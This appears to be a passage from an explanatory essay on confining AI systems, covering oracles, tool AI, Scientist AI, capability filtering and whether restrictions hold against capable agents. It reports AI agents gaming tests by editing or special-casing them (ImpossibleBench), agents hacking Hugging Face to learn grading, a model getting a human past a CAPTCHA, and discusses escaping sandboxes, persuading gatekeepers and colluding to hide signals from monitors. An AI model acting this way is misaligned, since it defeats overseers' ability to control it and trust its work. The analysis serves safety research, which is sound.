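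Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read its predictions.

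The same numbers show what the design prevents. An oracle with a reward for accuracy on published answers would look for a prediction $x$ that makes itself come true:

$$x = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6x, \qquad \text{so } x = 10.5.$$

It would be exactly right, and publishing its forecast would raise the company's profit from 6 to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's forecast is off by 1.8 and still moves the market a little, but the oracle gains nothing from moving it.

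When people ask an oracle for a warning, they want it to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes people will act on the prediction and make it false. An oracle rewarded for being right would have a reason to phrase its warnings so that they fail to prevent the harm.

The design limits what people can ask, because the automatic system must be able to score the answer after an erasure. For example, an oracle can usefully predict a medical treatment's effectiveness only if doctors will test the treatment even when nobody has seen the prediction. The operators also cannot put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might account for this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The design is also inefficient, since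 at an erasure rate of 1% the oracle gets feedback on only one question in a hundred. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning.

A deeper limitation is that the counterfactual oracle design changes the oracle's reward but does not strictly restrict its actions. The oracle can still write anything, and people will read most of its answers. The design therefore protects people only if the oracle pursues the reward its designers specified. If training had instead produced an AI whose objective was to be released, that AI could still gain from a manipulative answer in the 99% of cases where people read it.

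### Tool AI

An oracle of this kind is still an agent, because it chooses its answers to earn a reward. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that AI could work more like Google Maps, which finds a route but doesn't try to make anyone follow it. He called this *tool AI*. Like an agent, it would work out which action best achieves some aim, but instead of carrying out that action, it would show the user the result, its likely consequences and some alternatives, and leave the choice and the action to people.

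A tool can only compute and display results, but its user can still take any action. In the cheesecake example, a tool would list the plane ticket, the local shop and their prices, and the user would order locally and get 5. Permanently removing the ticket from the agent's menu would give the same result here, but it would be a mistake if somebody needed to fly to Japan. With a tool, the principal keeps the full menu and doesn't need to guess in advance which options are dangerous.

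Leaving the decision to the user works only if the user understands the options and the tool describes them accurately. The tool still determines which options appear first, so it can influence people, as an oracle's answers can. Having the user review each step is also slow. A user can review three shopping options, but not ten thousand steps in a software project, so users have a strong reason to let the tool carry out its own suggestions. For this reason, critics of tool AI expect agents to outcompete it.

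The engineer Eric Drexler extended the idea to a whole economy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One system might propose designs for a bridge, another look for flaws in them, and another estimate the cost. Developing new AI systems would also be divided into such tasks, so AI could keep improving without any single system pursuing long-term goals in the world.

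Drexler's proposal restricts each system, but together the systems could do nearly anything people asked, including building agents, as he acknowledged. He argues that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI without building a general-purpose agent, but he does not argue that nobody would build one.

### Scientist AI

A short program could turn a system that only gives advice into one that acts, by asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed an AI called *Scientist AI* that would have no goals of its own, even if it were very intelligent.

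Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the things it can do. An agent lacking any one of them would lose most of its power to escape human control. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. Boxing an AI removes some affordances, but they warn that it is hard to remove enough. A boxed AI can still influence its operators, and an AI that can act only over the internet is hardly restricted, since the head of an organisation could do the whole job remotely.

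Scientist AI would have no goals and few ways to act on the world. Its world model generates theories that might explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system can return only probabilities and the explanations behind them, so it can't send a message, run code or choose a plan.

Probabilities can still influence people, as when a forecast affects an election. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the Scientist AI to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist, much as a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. A second copy of the system could also check whether releasing an answer would do harm and, if so, withhold it.

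Bengio and colleagues define a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A program that sorts images into cats and dogs, and learns only to match the true probabilities, has no such preference. It would have one if its training counted mistakes about dogs twice as heavily as mistakes about cats. Bengio and colleagues would train Scientist AI on an objective for which every question has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions. A system that had learned this perfectly could not bias its answers towards an outcome. Real training only approximates this, so an AI could still develop hidden goals.

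In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work on oracles as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. Their approach is instead to train the AI inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

The approach has two main parts. The first is to rewrite the training data so that the system doesn't learn to imitate people. If a blog states that a drug is harmless, the system learns that the blog made this claim on a certain date. It separately assigns a probability to the drug being harmless. Similarly, it can learn from a politician's speech that some people seek power, without learning to seek power itself.

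The other part is to keep the effects of the system's answers out of its training. Developers must not reward an answer because of what happened after people read it, or choose between versions of the system by how well each performed in use. This rule is hard to follow because a company would normally keep the version its customers liked best.

The paper then proves a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would still carry too high a risk of serious harm with a safety check in place:

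$$P(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If a huge number of predictors were generated at random and grouped by how well they score on the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

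Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but don't measure either. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because many steps of a seriously harmful plan would each have to pass the safety check. The predictor would have to underestimate the danger consistently across those steps, and random errors would rarely make it do that. This is convincing if the errors are independent. But a single false belief, for instance that some chemical is harmless, would lower every estimate of danger that depended on it, and dangerous predictors might then be much more common. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because nothing in training rewards consistently underestimating danger. Training is therefore unlikely to favour dangerous predictors, but they could still become more common by accident.

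The paper lists its own limitations. It sets requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished method. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, misuse of the system, or agents built on top of it. The predictor might also hold beliefs that it can't express in words, so nobody could ask about them.

The first intended use of Scientist AI is to restrict other AIs. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. This resembles requiring a person's approval, but without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. The 2025 paper adds that the reviewer must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so Scientist AI would have to keep up as dangerous agents became more capable.

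Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it, according to LawZero (2026). The first working products are due in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so the case for Scientist AI still rests on theory. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped ordinary containment to cheat on the tasks they had been set.

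### Leaving out the knowledge

*Capability restriction* withholds knowledge from a system, whereas all these designs limit what a capable system can do with its knowledge. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that even an agent might be safe enough if its training covered only a narrow task, such as driving a car. They don't claim this removes all risk, and they note that several narrow systems might work together.

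A developer who wants a general-purpose model can instead filter particular subjects out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They searched the training data for suspicious terms, had a classifier judge the documents they found, and removed the dangerous ones. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data.

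To test whether the knowledge would return, the researchers trained the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, while safeguards that developers add to a finished model had typically failed within a few dozen. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool, so filtering works best together with limits on tools.

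Unlearning, which edits a model after training, takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, but the knowledge often comes back quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate one trained without the unwanted material. Even this idealised form of unlearning changed the model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability, so a little further training brought the behaviour back.

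The researchers got better results by training a new network on the unlearned model's outputs, so that it learned the behaviour without the hidden ability. A version that takes less computing power starts from a copy of the old network partly scrambled with random noise. In tests on language and arithmetic, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and needed only 60–80% of the computing power.

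Both methods suit subjects for which a developer can identify most of the relevant documents, such as growing dangerous viruses. They are less suited to persuasion and planning, which appear throughout human writing and which a useful oracle needs to understand. Filtering could more easily keep an oracle from learning about its own operators, making it harder for the oracle to tailor messages to them.

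### Confinement as a temporary aid

Advocates of confinement only need to show that it will last until the confined AI has helped people make later systems safe. If a confined system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each month, the chance of avoiding one is 79% over two years but only about 9% over twenty. Even the two-year odds are terrible, but people might accept them if the alternative were an unconfined AI with a greater chance of disaster. The monthly risk would probably also grow as the systems became more capable and people relied on them more.

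*An AI-in-a-box success model* argues that developers might be able to build a safe boxed oracle sooner than a safe free agent, because more kinds of AI would be safe as boxed oracles. The oracle would then have to be useful enough to keep anyone else from releasing a dangerous AI soon after.

In the essay's plan, people do the long-term thinking and ask the oracle only for technical help they can test. They might ask for a program that predicts share prices, run it, and reward the oracle only after the program makes money. The money could pay for an organisation that monitors other AI projects. The author admits that this particular plan is bad, and it doesn't explain how to make the other projects stop. A commenter on the essay suggests using the oracle to speed up research on making AI safe. Bengio and colleagues also list designing safer superintelligent systems as one of the main uses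 of Scientist AI, because they think relying on agents for that work would be particularly dangerous.

But safety research is harder to test than a trading program. People can see within days whether the program makes money, while a flawed method for controlling a future AI might look right until that AI existed. The essay says that "how can we create an aligned AGI" is not the kind of question to ask. Its method therefore works best for questions with quick, clear answers, so researchers would have to break the safety problem into such questions before the oracle could help much.

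The author also concedes that escape is not the greatest danger. An oracle could give its operators plans that look good but have subtle flaws that serve its own ends. If it would rather see another AI rule the world than its operators, nothing it tells them is worth having. The author hopes to avoid this by building an oracle that aims only at the reward for the current question, or one that would rather its operators stayed in power than that a rival AI took over. Both solutions depend on the AI's objective, which confinement was supposed to make unimportant. The commenter likes the first idea but doesn't think anyone knows how to verify or enforce it. Until someone does, the operators can safely use only answers they can check without trusting the oracle.

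## The view that restriction cannot hold against capable agents

Critics of confinement doubt it would work even as a temporary measure once an AI is more capable than the people who set its limits. The AI might find a harmful action that nobody blocked. It might do harm through a channel that its operators left open on purpose, or follow a strategy that no human would recognise as harmful. Even if a restriction did hold, the AI's owner might drop it to keep up with competitors. Any of these objections could be right even if the others are wrong.

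### Blocking one action leaves the next best

Suppose the cheesecake assistant has a fourth action, D, which is to pay a courier to fly to Japan and bring the ingredients back.

| Action | Value to the principal | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: order locally | 5 | 4 |
| B: buy the plane ticket | −10 | 6 |
| C: write a list | 2 | 1 |
| D: send a courier to Japan | −9 | 5 |

The agent still prefers B. When D was unavailable, removing B raised the principal's payoff from −10 to 5. Now removing B leads the agent to choose D, and the principal gets −9. The principal gains only one point despite correctly identifying the worst action and blocking it completely.

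Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Actions similar to a blocked high-scoring action usually score well for the same reason, so an agent that searches for high scores tends to settle on a close substitute. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the substitute may be just as dangerous.

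Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes smarter, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it looks for one that isn't on the list. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to pay humans to do so, and later to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After each correction, the AI seems fine until it is smart enough to think of another strategy. Eventually it becomes too capable for the programmers to change it against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

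The programmers in this story use penalties, but removing actions would work no better, since removing heroin as an option would leave cocaine available. Their main problem is that the action space keeps growing. A principal can inspect all four rows of the table above, but a more capable agent adds rows the principal has never seen.

Arbital limits the argument to agents that choose actions for their consequences, in settings that are too complicated for people to describe every alternative and where people can't state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is nearly equivalent. Chess is too complicated for that, but a chess program can recognise a win exactly, so its programmers don't need an endless series of corrections. In the real world,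 people can neither check every alternative nor specify exactly what they want. Businesses behave much like the AI in the story when a law bans a profitable practice and they replace it with one that barely complies.

A block-list can fail even when the principal anticipates most harmful actions. Suppose there are 20 harmful actions that the agent prefers to ordering locally, and the principal has a 90% chance of thinking of each one, independently of the others. The chance of thinking of all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Missing one may be nearly as bad as missing all of them, because the agent needs only one unblocked action.

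The standard reply is to use an allow-list, which names what the agent may do and excludes everything else. An allow-list containing only A and C excludes the courier even if nobody has thought of couriers, and it doesn't need updating when the agent becomes smarter. Arbital recommends this approach. Security engineers follow a similar principle, *least privilege*, when they grant a program only the permissions its task needs.

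However, an allow-list can still permit harmful actions if its entries are too broad. "Order from a local shop" also covers buying the shop's entire stock, or paying the shopkeeper to fly to Japan. A spending cap would rule those out, but no simple cap would rule out the harmful uses of "send email" or "run code", which cover a huge range of actions. Narrow entries, meanwhile, exclude useful actions that nobody thought to list, and those are largely why people want a general-purpose assistant. Allow-lists therefore answer the objection well for an agent with a narrow job, such as paying approved invoices, but much less well for one meant to help with anything.

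In a comment on the Arbital entry, a reader called Paul objects that nobody sensible would build an AI that maximises one goal by any method not on a forbidden list, because the design "looks totally doomed". He expects developers to avoid explicit goals, for instance by building systems that do what their overseers would approve of. Yudkowsky replies that such systems would probably end up maximising something too.

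Today's language models are somewhere in between. Nobody writes their goals down, and Wang and colleagues found that their preferences are only partly stable. If the assistant bought the plane ticket because it was confused, blocking such purchases may solve the problem, since the assistant has no particular reason to send a courier next. Blocking them achieves little if it bought the ticket because it values authentic ingredients. The objection therefore grows stronger as agents pursue their goals more consistently.

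Agents already find substitutes for blocked actions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old wiki website to communicate with each other during evaluations, despite restrictions on such communication. In the most prominent incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents got internet access and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

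### Harm through permitted channels

Every useful allow-list leaves at least one channel open. For a boxed AI, that channel is the text its operators read. Yudkowsky played the part of such an AI to test whether text alone could get it released.

In the AI-box experiment, a person playing a confined AI tries, by text chat, to persuade another person playing a gatekeeper to let it out. The gatekeeper wins by refusing until time runs out. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, Yudkowsky played five times against people who had approached him and who had to listen for at least two hours. Justin Corwin played 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Both men persuaded gatekeepers to let them out on many occasions, but not every time.

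Yudkowsky never published the text of his games, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded his gatekeepers. He may have found an argument that a real AI could use, or one that works only in a game, such as that letting him out would make other people take the danger seriously. The gatekeepers knew they were talking to a man and that releasing him would hurt nobody. Someone guarding a possibly dangerous AI would have more reason to refuse, although the AI might also have more to offer. The number of wins is therefore weak evidence of how often a trained operator would release an actual AI.

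If the reports are accurate, the games do refute the claim that an AI is harmless as long as it can only send text. One success is enough for that, and in these games the AI was only as persuasive as a human being. A low success rate would also be little comfort to a laboratory with many operators. If each operator had a 5% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one of 20 would do so is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

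Requiring two operators to agree would help a great deal if their decisions were independent. Each pair would then have a 0.25% chance of giving in, and the chance that at least one of 20 pairs gave in would be about 5%. But an argument that persuades one operator may well persuade a colleague with similar training and worries, so the true chances would be higher.

The game assumes that the gatekeeper can release the AI, but a laboratory can also build its system so that operators have no way to do so. Operators could still do things on the AI's behalf, and current models can already get people to help them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an OpenAI model that devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The person thus supplied the action that the puzzle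 was meant to prevent the model from taking.

Operators might protect themselves by acting only on answers they can check. Bloom and Multicore describe a tactic that would get around this rule. The AI predicts a disaster, waits for it to happen, and then tells its operators that it could have prevented the disaster had it been free. The operators can confirm that the prediction was correct, but this shows only that the AI is good at predicting, and an AI with harmful goals could make the same prediction. Operators who trusted the AI more after each correct answer would be mistaking evidence of its ability for evidence of its intentions.

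Armstrong's low-bandwidth oracle avoids most of this problem, but nobody can build a general assistant that way, so the objection remains serious for any AI that writes freely to people.

### Strategies that people could not recognise

Each failure so far involves something a person could understand, at least afterwards. Carlsmith considers AIs for which this may not be true. He defines a *rogue option* as a way for an AI to seek power against its principals' wishes. He thinks the main obstacle to removing these options is that an advanced AI might have strategies beyond human ability.

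A capable agent may find a harmful strategy that people could not have devised, in which case they can't block it in advance but might notice it under way. They may also fail to recognise the strategy as harmful even while watching it happen. A weak chess player facing a grandmaster couldn't have come up with the grandmaster's plan, and doesn't realise that a quiet pawn move threatens him. An allow-list doesn't solve this, because somebody has to judge that the permitted actions are harmless in every combination, which may be beyond human ability.

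Even recognisable strategies can succeed if reviewers see too few of the AI's actions. Suppose reviewers can always recognise a harmful action but have time to check only one action in a hundred, chosen at random. If an escape takes five actions, the chance that they check none of them is $0.99^5$, or about 95%. They would have to check about 13% of the AI's actions to have a 50% chance of catching it. If an escape takes a thousand actions, reviewers would almost certainly check some of them, but the AI could finish before anyone responded. Carlsmith calls the first problem oversight scarcity and the second oversight latency.

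He concludes that people would need superhuman help to restrict a superintelligence, and that this help would probably have to come from other AIs. He distinguishes *trusted* helpers, which people can assume are not secretly working against them, from *untrusted* ones. A weak model may be trustworthy but unable to understand what it is checking. Another copy of the powerful AI would understand it, but might approve harmful actions or deliberately leave a hole in the sandbox it was supposed to test.

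Some measures make such collusion harder. Developers can plant bad outputs and see whether the overseer reports them. They can also limit how the AIs communicate, and rephrase outputs before the overseer reads them, which may destroy a hidden signal. Carlsmith takes most of these ideas from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and thinks they are more promising for weaker systems. He calls the situation with superintelligences that people can't trust "pretty rough". Bengio hopes that Scientist AI can be the missing helper.

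Withholding capabilities doesn't solve the problem either, because a superintelligence has the worrying skills by definition. This argument is partly about terminology. A developer can still build something less capable, and that may be the wisest choice, but it means not building a superintelligence rather than making one safe. Carlsmith adds that the degree of capability still matters, because an AI may be far better than any human at hacking and still fail to get past defences maintained by somewhat weaker AIs.

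### Weaker systems and partial barriers

Carlsmith's main reply to his own argument is to restrict weaker systems and use them to prepare for stronger ones. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people take, but can greatly improve those precautions. If people could at least recognise every strategy available to such an AI, the worst form of the problem would disappear. But he warns that real systems have uneven abilities, so a model that is mediocre at most things could still be good enough at one thing to find a strategy its overseers would miss.

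Evidence from 2026 suggests that current safety depends on what the models can't do. In August, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low for its models as of July. The evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses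 Anthropic's argument but doesn't independently test the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on limited capabilities. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It expresses less confidence in the safeguards, rating them only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if a model were misaligned in all circumstances and nobody knew. It lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

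These limits, which nobody imposed as a restriction, will disappear as the models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had no active defenders.

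Developers who plan to rely on weaker systems need to notice when a system is no longer weak enough, and they may notice late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Carlsmith's other reply is that a barrier can be worth having even if a capable AI might get past it. An AI goes rogue only if its best rogue option looks better to it than its best alternative. Let $N$ be what the AI gets by cooperating, $W$ what it gets from a successful escape, and $L$ what it gets from a failed one. If it estimates its chance of success as $p$, it tries to escape only when

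$$pW + (1-p)L > N, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{N-L}{W-L}.$$

In the deployment game, the AI gets a payoff of 4 if it exploits its access and 2 if it complies. If its principal switches it off after a failed attempt, it gets 0, so it does best to comply unless it expects to succeed more than half the time. A sandbox with a 40% chance of escape would therefore deter it. The earlier calculation for a leaky restriction was less favourable because it assumed that the AI would exploit every failure of the restriction, whereas here the AI must decide whether to try without knowing if it will succeed.

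The same formula shows when deterrence fails. If a successful escape were worth 100 to the AI, a 2% chance of success would be enough to make an attempt break even. And if nobody notices failed attempts, the AI can go on complying after each one and still get 2. Then $L$ equals $N$, and any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. Partial barriers therefore deter an AI less the more it values escape and the harder its failed attempts are to detect. Confinement is supposed to protect people who don't know what an AI wants, so they can't tell in advance how well partial barriers will deter it.

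For these reasons, Carlsmith expects control over an AI's options to be most useful before superintelligence. He thinks that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, people will probably also need a mature science of shaping what AIs want.

### Why owners might drop restrictions

Even a restriction that no AI could defeat would fail if the AI's owner removed it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which mainly criticizes tool AI, argues that owners will be under constant pressure to do so.

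Part of the argument is that keeping a person in the process limits its speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, no improvement to the trading program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The pressure to remove the person grows as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to review it. Dropping the review cuts the total from 70 minutes to 60. If a later AI drafts the contract in one minute, dropping the review cuts the total from 11 minutes to one.

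Reviewers may also stop being useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, human players contributed by choosing among moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, so keeping a person in charge of each move had become a handicap. This was easy to see because chess has a clear winner. A reviewer's value is harder to see when an agent handles somebody's business correspondence, because a reviewer who prevents one disaster a year may seem only to slow the work down the rest of the time.

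The other part of the argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which outside tools to use will learn more efficiently than one that only receives data and returns answers. Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool. The agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating, and it can do better when action helps.

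This is the inequality for a lone agent again, and it needs similar assumptions. It holds only if the agent chooses well and results are measured by the agent's own objective. Gwern acknowledges part of this by requiring enough data for the agent to learn when not to act. If the agent's objective differs from the user's, a larger set of actions can leave the user worse off, as in the plane ticket example. The proof shows that agents can outperform tools, but not that users are better off with agents. The advantages in learning also don't require much freedom, since a system can choose its own training examples inside a laboratory without access to email.

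*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend its own release. If people ask it for the best plan using all the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself, so the most effective plan may be to let the AI do the work. The tool could recommend this without wanting anything, and its advice could even be right.

Consumer products in late 2026 have moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. ChatGPT began as a system that answered questions, but in September 2026 OpenAI added Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, describes them as working without any supervision or assistance. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Before the wider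 release, the company worked on making Dots more reliable and reducing the large amount of computing power they used. Dots compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. Scientist AI, by contrast, has no product on the market yet.

These products still have restrictions, though. Dots can use only the accounts and services that the user connects, and each Dot runs on its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI launched them on an existing model less than a day after delaying a newer one over safety concerns, so it was still taking some precautions despite the competition. But how much protection remains depends heavily on what users connect. Muse and Dots can read email, logins and calendar events, as Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. An agent that can use its owner's email and passwords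 has a large action space, even if the owner granted each permission separately.

Competition probably threatens some restrictions more than others. Requiring a person to approve every step holds agents back more as they get faster, so owners have a growing reason to drop it. A spending cap or a locked folder takes almost no time to enforce, however fast the agent is. Trading firms, for example, can't have a person approve orders that a program sends within fractions of a second, but they can limit how much the program may buy or sell in total. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, as an example of how hard it is for people to intervene in time. A tight automatic limit on the firm's total position could have contained the loss without slowing any individual trade.

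When a restriction puts a firm at a disadvantage, the firm and its rivals face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by dropping the restriction whatever the others do, but they and the public may be worse off if all of them drop it. A firm that is the only one to keep the restriction loses customers and has little effect on the overall risk. A law requiring the restriction would remove that disadvantage, at least among the firms it covers. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

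## The view that an agent also needs better permitted options

Critics of confinement ask what a restricted AI could still do, but its behaviour also depends on how much it gains by doing what people want. A restriction that leaves an agent little to gain from cooperating can push it towards the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. Supporters of this fourth view would still restrict AIs, but they would choose carefully which options to remove and would improve some of those that remain.

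### How a restriction can backfire

The calculation for partial barriers compared an AI's best rogue option with its best cooperative one, as Carlsmith does. With $p$ for the AI's estimated chance of success, and $S$, $F$ and $C$ for the values it places on success, failure and cooperating, the AI goes rogue if

$$pS + (1-p)F > C.$$

In the earlier calculation the barrier changed only $p$, but a real restriction often changes $C$ as well.

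Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision depends on how much she could take, how likely she is to get away with it and what happens if she doesn't. It also depends on how satisfied she is with her job and what she would have to do to carry out the theft. If she hates lying, she may turn down a theft that would probably succeed. The formula leaves out this cost, which could be subtracted from the left-hand side.

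Suppose $S = 1$, $F = 0$, $p = 0.20$ and $C = 0.30$. The rogue option is worth 0.20, so the AI cooperates. Its developers then tighten all its permissions. They close one of several escape routes, which lowers $p$ to 0.18. They also take away the computing time it could use as it liked and its means of objecting to a task, which lowers $C$ to 0.15. The rogue option is now worth more than cooperating, so the AI tries to escape.

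| What the developers do | $p$ | $C$ | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.30 | Cooperates, by a margin of 0.10 |
| Tighten all permissions | 0.18 | 0.15 | Goes rogue, by a margin of 0.03 |
| Close only the escape route | 0.18 | 0.30 | Cooperates, by a margin of 0.12 |
| Only add options the AI values | 0.20 | 0.40 | Cooperates, by a margin of 0.20 |

As with the cheesecake assistant, which options the developers remove matters more than how many. A restriction makes cooperating more attractive relative to going rogue only if it lowers the value of going rogue by more than it lowers the value of cooperating. Tightening all the permissions lowered the value of going rogue by 0.02 and the value of cooperating by 0.15, so it made cooperating relatively less attractive.

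Advocates of confinement could reply that the developers should have closed every escape route. If $p$ were zero, the AI would cooperate for any $C$ above zero, however dull its permitted options were. This reply works well for an agent that edits files in one folder, but less well for an AI that may have strategies people can't recognise. The example also assumes that the AI compares its options consistently, and nobody can yet measure these quantities in a real system. It shows that restriction can backfire, but not how often.

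### Giving an agent a way to stop

A coding agent with an impossible task and no way to hand it back can either keep failing or cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents in this position cheated, then tried both removing options and adding one.

They started with programming tasks from established benchmarks. Each task came with tests, which are short programs that check whether the agent's code works. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test required it to report that 7 is not prime. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed the altered tests had cheated.

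The harder set contained 349 tasks from real software projects. In the version where tests contradicted each other, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and its o3 model 49%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance. Read-only access worked well on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but it left other ways to cheat, a small-scale example of the nearest unblocked strategy. In one case, GPT-5 had created a value that counted as equal to any text, which let it satisfy two contradictory tests without editing either.

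The researchers then restored full access and let an agent that found an error in the task submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended its work immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, although every way of cheating was still available. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1's cheating was much weaker. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss of performance on ordinary tasks as relatively small.

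The agents already had an instruction to stop if the tests were wrong, but the program running the experiment kept returning failed work for another attempt, so they had no effective way to stop. Giving them one probably explains part of the improvement. But the new option also came with a fresh reminder that the task might contain errors, and wording alone can have a large effect. On an easier set of tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from over 85% to 1% without changing the actions available to it. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the option from the effect of the reminder.

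Cheating on an impossible test is also very different from seeking power. These were 2025 models under no threat, and nothing suggests that they weighed a rogue option against a cooperative one. Still, the option to hand a task back took little effort to add, and monitoring was no substitute for it, because AI monitors caught only 42–65% of the cheating on the harder tasks. If a developer has to choose between locking another file and adding such an option, the result favours trying the option.

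### Five difficulties in rewarding cooperation

Carlsmith uses the phrase *rewarding cooperation* for any change that makes an AI's best cooperative option better by its own objective. He counts Anthropic's decision to let Claude end some conversations as an early example. In the deployment game, if the AI's payoff for complying rose from 2 to 3, it would exploit its access only if it thought its chance of success was above 75%, up from 50%. Carlsmith is much warier, for both moral and practical reasons, of making failure more painful for the AI.

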